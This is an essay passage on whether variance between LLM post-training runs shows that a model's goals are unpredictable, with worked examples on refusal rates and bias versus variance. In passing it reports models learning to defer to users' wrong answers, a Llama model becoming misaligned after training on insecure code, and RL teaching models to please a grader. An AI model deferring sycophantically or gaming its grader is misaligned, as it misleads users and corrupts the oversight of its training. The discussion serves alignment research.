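LeCun's comparison with the steam engine fits benchmark skill well, because the owner of a weak engine notices that it does less work. Cryptography is a better comparison for refusals. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) tells cryptography students that their field was close to alchemy before Claude Shannon and others gave it a theory. A broken cipher can appear to work every day because its users don't see the attacker who reads their messages. Similarly, a safety-trained model's good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence about how it will respond to someone trying to make it misbehave.

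This evidence comes mainly from open recipes and published studies. Lambert's Cornell talk cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. These companies may know more than they publish about how far a recipe's settings can vary before results suffer.

### From variance to doubts about alignment

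Some people argue from run-to-run variance that if developers can't make the same model twice, they can't know what goals a model will have. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* makes a careful version of this argument. It calls training *path-dependent* if details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the examples, change the outcome. Path-dependent runs may solve the training task by different internal methods, which then lead to different behaviour in new situations. Developers therefore can't predict a model's behaviour from the recipe alone and may have to examine the model itself.

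The weak step is inferring different methods from different scores. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 true-or-false questions, models A and B each answer 900 correctly. They share 50 mistakes, and each makes 50 that the other doesn't, so they disagree on 100 questions. If A's own 50 mistakes are scattered over every subject, the two models probably differ only in small details of skill, as equally good classifiers often do. But if all 50 are on questions where the user insists on a wrong answer, A has learned to defer to users and B hasn't. The scores and the amount of disagreement are the same in both cases, so we have to look at which questions each model got wrong to tell whether their behavior differs systematically.

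Differences among runs are therefore evidence of unpredictable goals only if they are larger than evaluation noise, follow a pattern across many situations (including ones unlike the training data), and are unlikely to have a simpler cause, such as a difference in skill or a habit of answering. The Greek run with the low logic score fails the last condition, because a changed habit of answering explains most of the drop in its score.

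Other results come closer. The 100 BERT models relied on the word-overlap shortcut to very different degrees, but they differed in the rule they followed and hardly in their goals. In Zhong's experiment, a few of the 60 runs produced models that claimed human-like feelings, but the recipe let each model choose its own reward. A closer result is that Llama 3.1 70B became significantly misaligned after training on insecure code with one seed but not with the other, although the effect was in the same direction both times.

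The stability of refusals across post-training seeds is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, but it isn't conclusive. Two models can refuse the same requests for different reasons, and the difference may affect their behavior only in situations nobody has tested. Developers have good grounds to doubt that they can infer a model's goals from its recipe alone, but much weaker grounds to believe that each new seed produces a model with different goals.

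Low variance wouldn't remove the doubt either, because a recipe can give the same bad result every time. If a developer has a target for some behaviour, the average squared miss over many runs is

(recipe mean − target)² + variance between runs

Suppose a model should refuse 95% of a certain kind of dangerous request. Three runs of recipe A refuse 91%, 95% and 99%, and three runs of recipe B all refuse 80%. The average squared distance from the target is about 11 for A and 225 for B. Recipe B is perfectly repeatable, but every model it produces is less safe than the worst one from A.

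Some harms from post-training are consistent across runs. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning made models more harmful regardless of the seed. Reinforcement learning that teaches models to please a grader could also make them more harmful in every run.

Consistency means that testing one model can reveal a fault that all the others share, but it also removes the option of choosing a better run. If one run in five lacks a fault, ten runs will include at least one model without it 89% of the time. If every run has the fault, training more models won't help and the developer has to change the recipe. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* makes a similar point about screening models by their internal workings, which helps only if some of the models pass. Whether choosing among runs or changing the recipe, the developer needs a test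 that can detect the fault.
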